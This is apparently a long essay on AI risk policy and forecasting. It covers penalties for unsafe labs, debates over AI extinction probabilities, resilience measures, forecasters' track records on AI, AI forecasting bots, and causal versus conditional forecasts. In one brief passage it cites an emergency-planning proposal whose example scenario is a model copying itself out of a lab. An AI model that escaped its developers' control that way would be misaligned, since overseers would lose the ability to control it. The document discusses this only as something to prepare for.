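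The numbers also come from assumptions. Nobody has established how much faster a real lab becomes by skipping safety work, so a regulator can't use 33% and 78% as real thresholds. Actual labs differ in size and can take some precautions while skipping others, which Han and colleagues leave to later research. There are only a few frontier labs, and their executives plan around what they expect rivals to do, whereas the simulated developers mostly copy whichever developers are doing well. The model is still useful because it shows that a penalty can help at one level of risk and do damage at another, which a regulator could easily overlook.

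In the model, rival developers reward and penalize one another, whereas in reality most rewards and penalties would come from governments, courts and insurers. A government can pay for rewards with public money, so participating labs don't have to slow down to help a competitor. Labs that tried to discipline one another directly could break competition law, and Weil suggests that exemptions may be worth considering to reduce the pressure to race.

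## The case for preparing without relying on forecasts

A regulator considering penalties for unsafe developers needs some idea of how high the risk is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of human extinction caused by AI. They don't object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event, but they do object to governments restricting what people may do because of these particular probabilities.

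One argument against relying on forecasts is that a government owes its citizens reasons for its policies. A government that banned companies from publishing AI models for anyone to download would take something valuable from many people, so it would have to explain why. If its reason is a forecast, the forecaster must be able to show how they arrived at it.

### Where a probability could come from

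Most estimates of risk are based on past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. To forecast the risk of human extinction from AI, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. None of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

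A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The danger from AI depends on research progress and government decisions, and no comparable theory exists for these.

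That leaves the forecaster's judgment. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly the same speculation ordinary people make, with hardly any quantitative models.

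### What a track record can show

A forecaster's overall record may not show an official whether to trust their estimates of rare disasters. Suppose two forecasters agree on everything except rare disasters, to which one always gives a 2% chance and the other 0.1%. Their records on elections and product launches are identical, so only questions about rare disasters can show which of them is right.

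Over 150 independent questions of that sort, the chance of at least one disaster would be 95% if the true risk were 2%, and 14% if it were 0.1%. A record with no disasters would therefore be strong evidence against the 2% forecast. But exactly one disaster would be about equally likely either way (15% and 13%), so it would barely help distinguish the two forecasts. An official who wanted less than a 5% chance of choosing the wrong forecaster, whichever was right, would need about 240 questions, which would take 240 years at one question a year.

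The disagreement barely affects the Brier score. If the true risk is 0.1%, answering 2% worsens the expected score by (0.02 − 0.001)², or 0.00036. Answering 50% when the true chance is 51.9% worsens it by the same amount. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill at the coin flips scores about 0.125. One who has no skill at the rare events but is moderately good at the coin flips gets a better score, about 0.10.

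Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score. This figure is misleading because it assumes that the two answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions outweigh the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, including about 1,000 with a true chance below 1%. However, nobody has 1,000 resolved questions about AI disasters.

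*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) reports simulations in which giving rare events more weight in the score helped little. Seismologists also struggle to score forecasts of rare events, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before looking at any observations, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the rival forecasts. Forecasts of AI catastrophe would fail that check.

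### Sempere's hurdles

Bad incentives can make records even less informative. Sempere, a forecaster, considers a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year, where the first one takes 50 years to arrive on average. Until then, people who say 2% have worse records than people who say almost 0%, so anyone who hires forecasters by their records will tend to hire those who ignore the danger. Even after 50 years with one pandemic, a forecaster who said 2% every year would have a total Brier score of 0.98, barely better than the 1.00 of one who said 0%.

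Forecasters can also improve their records by choosing easy questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should, to protect her average, skip every question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI risk forecasts are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also argue that the logarithmic score encourages high answers, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong. This last argument is weak, because someone who thinks 0.01% and 2% are equally likely to be right gets the best expected score by answering about 1%, the average of the two, which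 is also the correct figure for calculating expected harm.

Sempere doubts that forecasting habits that work in the short run also work over decades. He also thinks the most important questions resolve too late to help anyone, and that a forecast of high risk may prompt precautions that make the forecast look wrong afterwards. His colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI", so two forecasters can give different dates without disagreeing.

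Many forecasts are also unconnected to any decision. One of the first questions in Metaculus' AI progress tournament was how many papers on language processing researchers would post online by 2030. Sempere would rather ask whether a particular safety research agenda will succeed, though he admits such questions may be harder to forecast well. He doesn't want to abandon forecasting, because the alternatives may be worse. People who plan around scenarios, for instance, may be even more confident that they know what is coming, and may have no way of noticing that all their scenarios are wrong.

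### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they call this approach resilience, meaning a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Governments could pay experts to find security flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids, which often can't defend themselves. They could also improve screening of synthetic DNA orders and track dangerous materials, which an attacker needs whether the instructions came from an AI model or a textbook.

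Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with trying to keep capable models away from dangerous people. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent. Models that anyone can download are at most months behind the best ones, so they think restrictions can delay access only briefly. A discovery that made training much cheaper could eliminate even that delay, and a country that had relied on restrictions would be badly prepared.

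Resilience also suits AI because its effects on society are harder to predict than its abilities. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay on what AI would be like in 2026 was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, while few foresaw that overly agreeable chatbots would feed some users' delusions.

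In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues extend the argument to institutions. They accept that AI could transform society but expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials unless regulators find faster ways to test drugs. On this view, making models behave as intended is only one defence among many. They also announce a research organisation that will measure, among other things, how far AI has automated AI research, partly to get early warning. For that warning, they rely on measurements of the present more than on probabilities of distant events.

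In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam criticises "predict-then-act" planning, which stalls when people can't agree on a forecast and fails when they agree on a wrong one. Mengesha sets out an alternative called robust decision making, in which planners test each policy against hundreds of plausible futures, see where it fails, and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. Mengesha also proposes a public registry in which AI labs, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies, such as a model copying itself out of a lab. These organisations could post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

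Governments have done little of this. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the number of US agencies and legislators who would have to cooperate, which makes it tempting to give orders to a few AI companies instead. Mengesha adds that resilience benefits society broadly, while the burden falls on whoever has to slow down or keep spare capacity. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. The term "resilience" is also vague. More than 50 experts consulted for ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* couldn't fully agree on a definition, so a government could easily spend money on "resilience" that protects nobody.

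### Forecasters preparing for surprises

*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* (2026), by the head of the forecasting group Sentinel, points out that AI is changing so fast that forecasts may not be useful even a few years ahead. It also advises against relying too heavily on a list of named threats, partly because attackers adapt. If a country defends itself well against biological weapons, an attacker may choose something else. Governments and donors should therefore also invest in rapid response to unforeseen emergencies.

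Forecasts would still help to release money quickly. Suppose a donor promises $100 million for cyber defence once an AI-enabled attack causes over $1 billion in damage. If she thinks this will never happen, she expects to pay nothing, and the promise protects against her being wrong. She could also agree to release the money earlier, when a trusted forecast puts the chance of such an attack at 5% or 50%. If the forecasts are calibrated, a 5% warning will be a false alarm 19 times out of 20, so money released at that point should go to things that are useful anyway, such as training emergency staff.

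### A general measure and a specific one

Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures against a pandemic that someone creates with AI's help. It can pay for disease monitoring and spare hospital beds, which also help in natural outbreaks, or restrict the release of models that are good at biology. The total costs in the table are invented and include both the cost of the measure and the harm that still occurs.

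| Measure | AI-assisted attack | No such attack |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and hospital beds | 60 | 5 |
| Restricting models | 30 | 20 |

If the government did nothing, the loss would be 100 with an attack and 10 without one, since natural outbreaks would still happen. Monitoring is better than doing nothing in both cases, so the government can justify it without forecasting an attack. Restricting models is better than doing nothing only if the chance of an attack is above 12.5%, and better than monitoring only if it is above 33%. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 12% would disagree greatly about the danger but could agree on monitoring.

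The result depends on the size of the disaster. If an attack would do a hundred times as much harm, so that the figures in the first column were 6,000 and 3,000, restricting models would be better than monitoring whenever the chance of one was above about 0.5%. Someone who put the chance at 2% would then choose restrictions, someone who put it at 0.1% would choose monitoring, and we couldn't tell from their track records which to trust.

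### Choosing what to prepare for

Critics can reply that deciding what to prepare for already requires a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments must set priorities, and note that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. That is surely because officials think an invasion very unlikely. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for plausible and consequential AI scenarios without first agreeing on their probabilities, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan, but somebody still has to decide which scenarios are plausible.

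Avoiding probabilities wouldn't necessarily favour resilience either. A government that looked only at each option's worst outcome in the first table would restrict models, since that costs at most 30, compared with 60 for monitoring. It would make the same choice if it wanted to minimise its greatest possible regret, which is 15 with restrictions and 30 with monitoring. Monitoring is the better choice only because of the forecast that an attack is fairly unlikely.

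Some resilience proposals also rely on forecasts. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, lists measures that help however AI develops, but also some that assume humans will stay in control of it. The measures that rely on this assumption could be a poor use of money if it is wrong.

The reply therefore shows that officials need some estimate of probabilities, but not that they need precise ones. Suppose $10 million spent on DNA screening would prevent 10% of the harm from one kind of disaster, and the same money spent on backup power would prevent 5% of the harm from another, equally bad one. Screening is the better buy unless the second disaster is more than twice as likely as the first. An official can often judge that without knowing whether either risk is 0.1% or 2%.

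Officials can also study the size of a loss separately from its probability. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. This would help officials rank preparations, though any price would still include a guess about how likely the event is.

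Rough judgments are least adequate for expensive restrictions meant to prevent enormous disasters, because the decision can depend on whether the probability of disaster is 0.1% or 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but a reader objected that this is hard to reconcile with their view that nobody can estimate that risk reliably. The reader added that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible. Resilience may not meet that standard, since hospital beds and backup power would do little against a disaster that killed everyone. Mengesha, who wants much more investment in emergency response, accepts that prevention still has a higher expected value for existential risks.

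## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Many decisions need only rough probabilities, but officials should know how rough those probabilities are and whether they tend to be too high or too low. Some forecasts about AI are now old enough to check.

### Milestones that came early

The largest set comes from the XPT, the 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters failed to agree about extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of its 172 questions that have resolved. On four measures of AI progress, both groups thought the actual outcome unlikely:

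| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

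If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

The same people did much better on other subjects. Across the resolved questions, which also covered weapons and clean energy, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat the trend formula.

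Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In August and September 2025, FRI's expert panel, LEAP, answered a question about the Millennium Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, that would be about 6% a year.

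In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians consider the dense, 166-page proof correct but have so far learned little from it.

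A second problem was solved on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He developed it with the company's model Claude. Two groups certified the proof the next day, after computers checked its 17 million lines, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Until recently, some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035. As late as October, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might solve it together by 2050, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* recounts.

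The 5% forecast is close to the historical rate of about 4% a year, since mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 26 years. But Martin Hairer, a mathematician who later joined an OpenAI advisory panel, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next one solved. A forecaster who had asked a few specialists might have given a probability well above 5%.

### Different errors for different questions

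AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey in which people forecast AI developments in 2025. Their combined forecasts were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the only benchmark that forecasters clearly got wrong was Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Their median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Many also misjudged companies' incentives, expecting labs to avoid publishing high scores because evidence of hacking ability would attract scrutiny.

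Some prominent people have made the opposite error about adoption. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks bold public predictions and had settled five of them by September 2026. Only the prediction about the Olympiad gold medal was correct. Three of the four wrong predictions concerned work: that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their boldness can't represent forecasters in general, but they are a reason not to assume that everything to do with AI will happen sooner than people expect.

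In its *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project probably also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. It explains that it published the scenario before a study by METR, a group that tests AI systems, found evidence of AI slowing people down. The AI Futures Project judged that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had estimated for early 2025.

Forecasts of societal harm have hardly any track record, so we don't know whether they are too high or too low. LEAP's forecasts of a major harmful event extend to 2050, and nobody can score a forecast of extinction. Much of the harm depends on how people use AI and how well others defend themselves, so it would be a mistake to raise these forecasts simply because AI has beaten expectations on mathematics tests. A labour ministry that raised its forecasts of job losses for the same reason could end up retraining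 people whose jobs were safe.

### One big surprise, or a method that fails?

Several forecasts that were too low may reflect a single piece of bad luck. AI's abilities tend to improve together, because the same advances in computing power and training help with mathematics, reading and exam questions. If overall progress is faster than expected, forecasts on all of these will be too low.

Under the superforecasters' probabilities, the chance of all four outcomes in the table depends heavily on how closely the outcomes were linked. If they were independent, the chance was 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, and forecasters who gave the combination a realistic chance would almost certainly have been using a better method. If the Olympiad medal guaranteed the other three, the chance was 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, and good forecasters are sometimes that unlucky.

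Asking more questions at the same time adds less evidence when the errors are correlated. If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of *r*, the questions provide about as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 40 questions provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

The other explanation is that the superforecasters' usual method works badly for AI. They generally start with a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and adjust it slightly for the details of the case. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may work less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea. In AI, the big idea is scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data.

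We can partly separate the two explanations by looking at when people made their forecasts. A surprise in 2025 can explain why many forecasts from 2022 were wrong, but people forecasting in summer 2026 already knew about the Olympiad medal and could have adjusted. They still gave a 5% chance to an event that happened within months. That favours the second explanation, although a 5% event happens one time in 20. The 2025 survey is evidence against it, because forecasts of most benchmarks were about right that year. However, its respondents were different people forecasting only a year ahead, and many may already have been extrapolating trends.

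Forecasters may have underestimated AI progress because one surprise affected many forecasts at once, or because they started from base rates. One good test would be to give two groups the same new questions every January, with one group starting from base rates and the other from trends in computing power and test scores. If one surprise caused the past errors, the base-rate group should overestimate progress in about half of future years. If starting from base rates caused them, that group should keep underestimating progress, while the trend group should err in both directions.

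Suppose a faulty forecasting method would underestimate AI progress in nine years out of ten, and a sound one in five out of ten. Another year of underestimates would then favour the explanation that the method is faulty over the explanation that a single surprise caused the earlier errors, but only by 1.8 to 1. A year of overestimates would favour the single surprise by 5 to 1, so it would be stronger evidence about which explanation is right.

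### How fast careful forecasts move

Forecasts about AI can also become outdated before anyone acts on them. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its expected dates much closer in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the contributors now think it more likely than not that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, unless progress is deliberately and substantially slowed. Earlier, the contributor with the shortest timeline had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group based the change mainly on its estimate of how much AI was already accelerating research at one lab.

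The AI Futures Project got this kind of estimate wrong for early 2025, and it has described its uncertainty about the speed-up as very wide. Better measurement inside the labs could therefore change the forecast a lot in either direction.

A large revision doesn't by itself show that the earlier forecast was bad. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives an event a 20% chance. Her forecast should later reach 60% in at most a third of such cases, because the event would happen in 60% of the cases that reach 60%, and 60% of a third is already 20%. An occasional jump of that size is normal. But if her revisions are usually in the same direction, she could have predicted them, and her first forecast should have been further in that direction.

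Surveys of AI researchers show even larger shifts. Sarma and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023, the median predicted date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. These milestones sound similar, yet their dates are 69 years apart, and rewording a question about a single milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Planners should therefore pay little attention to the exact year in any of these surveys and repeat the surveys often.

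### AI systems on ForecastBench

Abaluck's proposal relies on AI systems that can forecast well. ForecastBench tests AI systems on dataset questions about series such as share prices and economic statistics, and on market questions from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It splits questions into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines several models.

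Systems described as "indistinguishable" from superforecasters may still differ from them in accuracy. If Google DeepMind's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 14% of the time. For Cassi, the figure is 41%. The comparison also uses superforecasters' answers from 2024, so FRI has to estimate how they would have done on questions they never saw. It planned to collect new answers in autumn 2026.

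Abaluck had used ForecastBench data a month earlier and reached a less favourable conclusion. When many models compete, the top result usually reflects luck as well as skill, so to remove the effect of luck he chose a model for each round using only its results in earlier rounds. The models he chose for 2025–26 were significantly better than the best of 2024 (*p* = 0.013). They were roughly as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than superforecasters.

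Abaluck also had to compare new models with old human forecasts, because people had answered only one set of questions, in July 2024. He linked the periods using two models that overlapped for six rounds in 2025. GPT-4.1's Brier score was on average 0.015 better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, with a deviation of up to 0.026 in a single round, which is large compared with the gap he was trying to measure. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses. The newest specialised systems may well have closed that gap, but neither study can show it as convincingly as new human forecasts on the same questions would.

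Another weakness of the market questions is that ForecastBench shows the AI systems the current market price, so a system can do well by copying it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to look for faults, but Wilson's results for Metaculus aside, an independent check of the same benchmark is also discouraging. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the market price, and none did better by more than luck could explain.

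Market prices are good forecasts, so matching them is an achievement. But Abaluck's evaluators would have to forecast events that may have no market to copy, such as a disaster caused by an unreleased model. ForecastBench would need to hide the prices to test how well the evaluators would do without them.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus makes a cleaner comparison by giving its professional forecasters and the bots the same new questions and hiding the professionals' answers from the bots. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it. The bots' score is roughly 100 times the logarithm of that ratio, so zero means a tie.

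| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means 99.7% as much. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). In spring, the bots and professionals both answered 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could have been clearly better or the bots slightly better. According to Metaculus, the professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but the bots often won by larger margins when they did better.

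Individual professionals still have an advantage. In summer, four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, compared with nine in spring. Combining bots helps only if they are good. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten. A regulator that wanted several AI evaluators, as Abaluck proposes, should therefore test each one before including it in an average.

On 5 September 2026 AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No bot had won before. But a Cup has only about fifty questions, and luck has a large effect on the ranking. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments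 to exhibition matches.

Forecasters underestimated this progress too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July, Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in a LEAP survey published in February expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028. That forecast could still be right, since AI has so far only matched them. Metaculus (2026) instead extrapolated the trend and projected that AI could surpass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

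Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI won't forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained people. They think much of the remaining error comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. A rough tie between the best bots and trained people is consistent with their prediction. If the bots became clearly more accurate over the next year or two, that would count against it.

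### From the next few months to the next few decades

AI has done well mostly on questions that resolve within months. Examples from the spring tournament are how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved questions on that benchmark also lean towards the shortest horizons.

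Forecasts are less accurate for more distant events, even within a year. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That advantage is impressive, but it is little evidence of how accurately they could forecast events in 2050.

Sempere's doubt that short-run habits carry over to longer questions applies to bots too. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice about elections and car deliveries, but a model following it in 2022 would probably have made the same mistakes about mathematics benchmarks as the superforecasters.

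Telling the model to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't fix the problem, according to FRI researchers. Astral Codex Ten had suggested to them a prompt that told the model to share the views of groups such as the AI Futures Project. The researchers said the model then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply. For example, rapid progress should raise the chance that AI will automate a lab's research by 2028 but lower the chance that a five-year safety project will finish in time to be useful. A donor comparing safety projects would need the model to distinguish these effects.

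Agreement between AI forecasting systems isn't much reassurance either. When Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked two systems about a treaty between the US and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres, one gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. Both may have relied on the same news and habits of reasoning. Alexander, whose political allies were spending money to get such a treaty, didn't change his mind, because he thought the systems hadn't proved themselves on questions like this one. That objection is reasonable, but people could use it to dismiss any forecast they dislike.

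Researchers could test long-range skill without waiting decades by giving a model only old information and asking it about events that have since happened. Forecasting companies already do this over shorter periods to improve their systems. But later information can leak into these tests. One such test gave an AI system a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters, but the researchers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* concludes that leakage or luck could still explain the claims of parity it examined.

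### Finding people who have been right about AI

An official might prefer to consult people who have forecast AI well. The XPT gives some support for choosing AI experts over superforecasters, since the experts gave higher probabilities to all four AI outcomes. The strength of that support again depends on how correlated the outcomes were. If they were independent, the experts' forecasts made all four about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. If they were as closely linked as possible, the experts' forecasts made all four less than 4 times as likely (8.6 to 2.3).

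The experts may also have been right about AI because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field. The XPT's climate questions suggest this, since the experts were again more optimistic than the superforecasters but this time less accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

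Someone who always predicts fast progress will look skilled after several years of it. To tell skill from optimism, we need to check whether she also correctly predicted what wouldn't happen. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay about 2026 did well on technology but badly on its social effects, so his record is a better reason to consult him about the next models than about how voters will react to them. Surveying the same people about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion can reveal which subjects each of them predicts well.

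Even a good record on near-term questions may not help officials choose between forecasts of the largest risks. The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not reliably more or less worried than the rest. The forecasters' accuracy so far therefore gives an official little reason to prefer either the side that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% or the side that put it at 0.12%.

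More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

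## Whether conditional forecasts show what a decision would cause

An official deciding whether to pause AI development needs causal forecasts, which statisticians write as P(disaster | do(pause)) and P(disaster | do(no pause)). A conditional forecast instead gives P(disaster | pause), the chance of disaster in cases where a pause happens. Even an accurate one can mislead her, because governments don't pause at random.

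### When pauses predict disasters

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI incident in the next year. The government has an 80% chance of pausing AI development after an incident, and a 5% chance of doing so if nothing goes wrong. A pause lowers the risk of a later disaster from 30% to 20% if there has been an incident, and from 5% to 2.5% if there hasn't. In 1,000 such cases, we would expect these results:

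| | With a pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident (200 cases) | 32 disasters in 160 cases (20%) | 12 in 40 (30%) |
| No serious incident (800 cases) | 1 in 40 (2.5%) | 38 in 760 (5%) |
| All 1,000 cases | 33 in 200 (16.5%) | 50 in 800 (6.25%) |

Pausing in every case would lead to disaster 6% of the time (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2.5%), compared with 10% for never pausing (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%). But disasters follow 16.5% of the pauses that officials actually choose and only 6.25% of their decisions not to pause. A perfect conditional forecaster would give these last two figures, and an official who took the difference between them as the effect of a pause would conclude that pausing adds about ten percentage points of risk.

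The incident is a confounder, meaning it affects both the decision and the outcome. The calculation removes its influence by comparing pauses with non-pauses within each row, then weighting the rows by how common they are. This works only if the forecaster accounts for every important confounder and does not adjust for anything the pause itself changes. If a pause helps by giving labs time to fix security flaws, comparing only cases with equal numbers of flaws would hide that benefit.

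The same problem affects some of the forecasts officials already have. In the 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, participants thought it less likely that more than ten organisations would lead AI in 2030 if the US government adopted certain hardware policies. But governments might adopt such policies because a few companies were already pulling ahead, so the policies may not cause the whole difference.

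An official who decides today already knows whether an incident has happened. If the forecaster knows too, both are looking at the same row of the table, and the comparison is sound. The bias, which Hanson calls decision selection bias, comes from information that will influence the decision but that forecasters don't yet have.

### Two coins on Manifold

A blogger called Dynomight devised a thought experiment about this bias. In 2025 Bolton Bailey, the Manifold user who had questioned Geodesic's ranking rule, tried it with real traders. Hanson describes the rules in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59% chance of being a coin that always landed heads and a 41% chance of being one that always landed tails. Each coin had its own market, and the organiser would reveal which side coin B always landed on 24 hours before trading closed. He would then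 flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it landed heads, and cancel the other market.

Before the reveal, coin A was slightly more likely to land heads. Yet coin B's price rose to $0.90.

The refunds explain why. Suppose a trader pays *x* for a contract on coin B. There is a 59% chance that the coin is all heads, in which case its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and she will get $1. There is a 41% chance that it is all tails. She then gets her money back if the organiser cancels the market, which has probability *q*, and nothing if he flips the coin anyway. She breaks even when *x* = 0.59 + 0.41*qx*, which gives

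*x* = 0.59/(1 − 0.41*q*)

The contract is worth 59 cents if *q* is zero and a dollar if a refund is certain. A price of 90 cents implies that traders put *q* at 84%. Hanson's version of the calculation also allows for the opposite mistake, where the organiser doesn't flip an all-heads coin. If both mistakes are equally likely, the same price implies that traders expected the wrong choice about 14% of the time.

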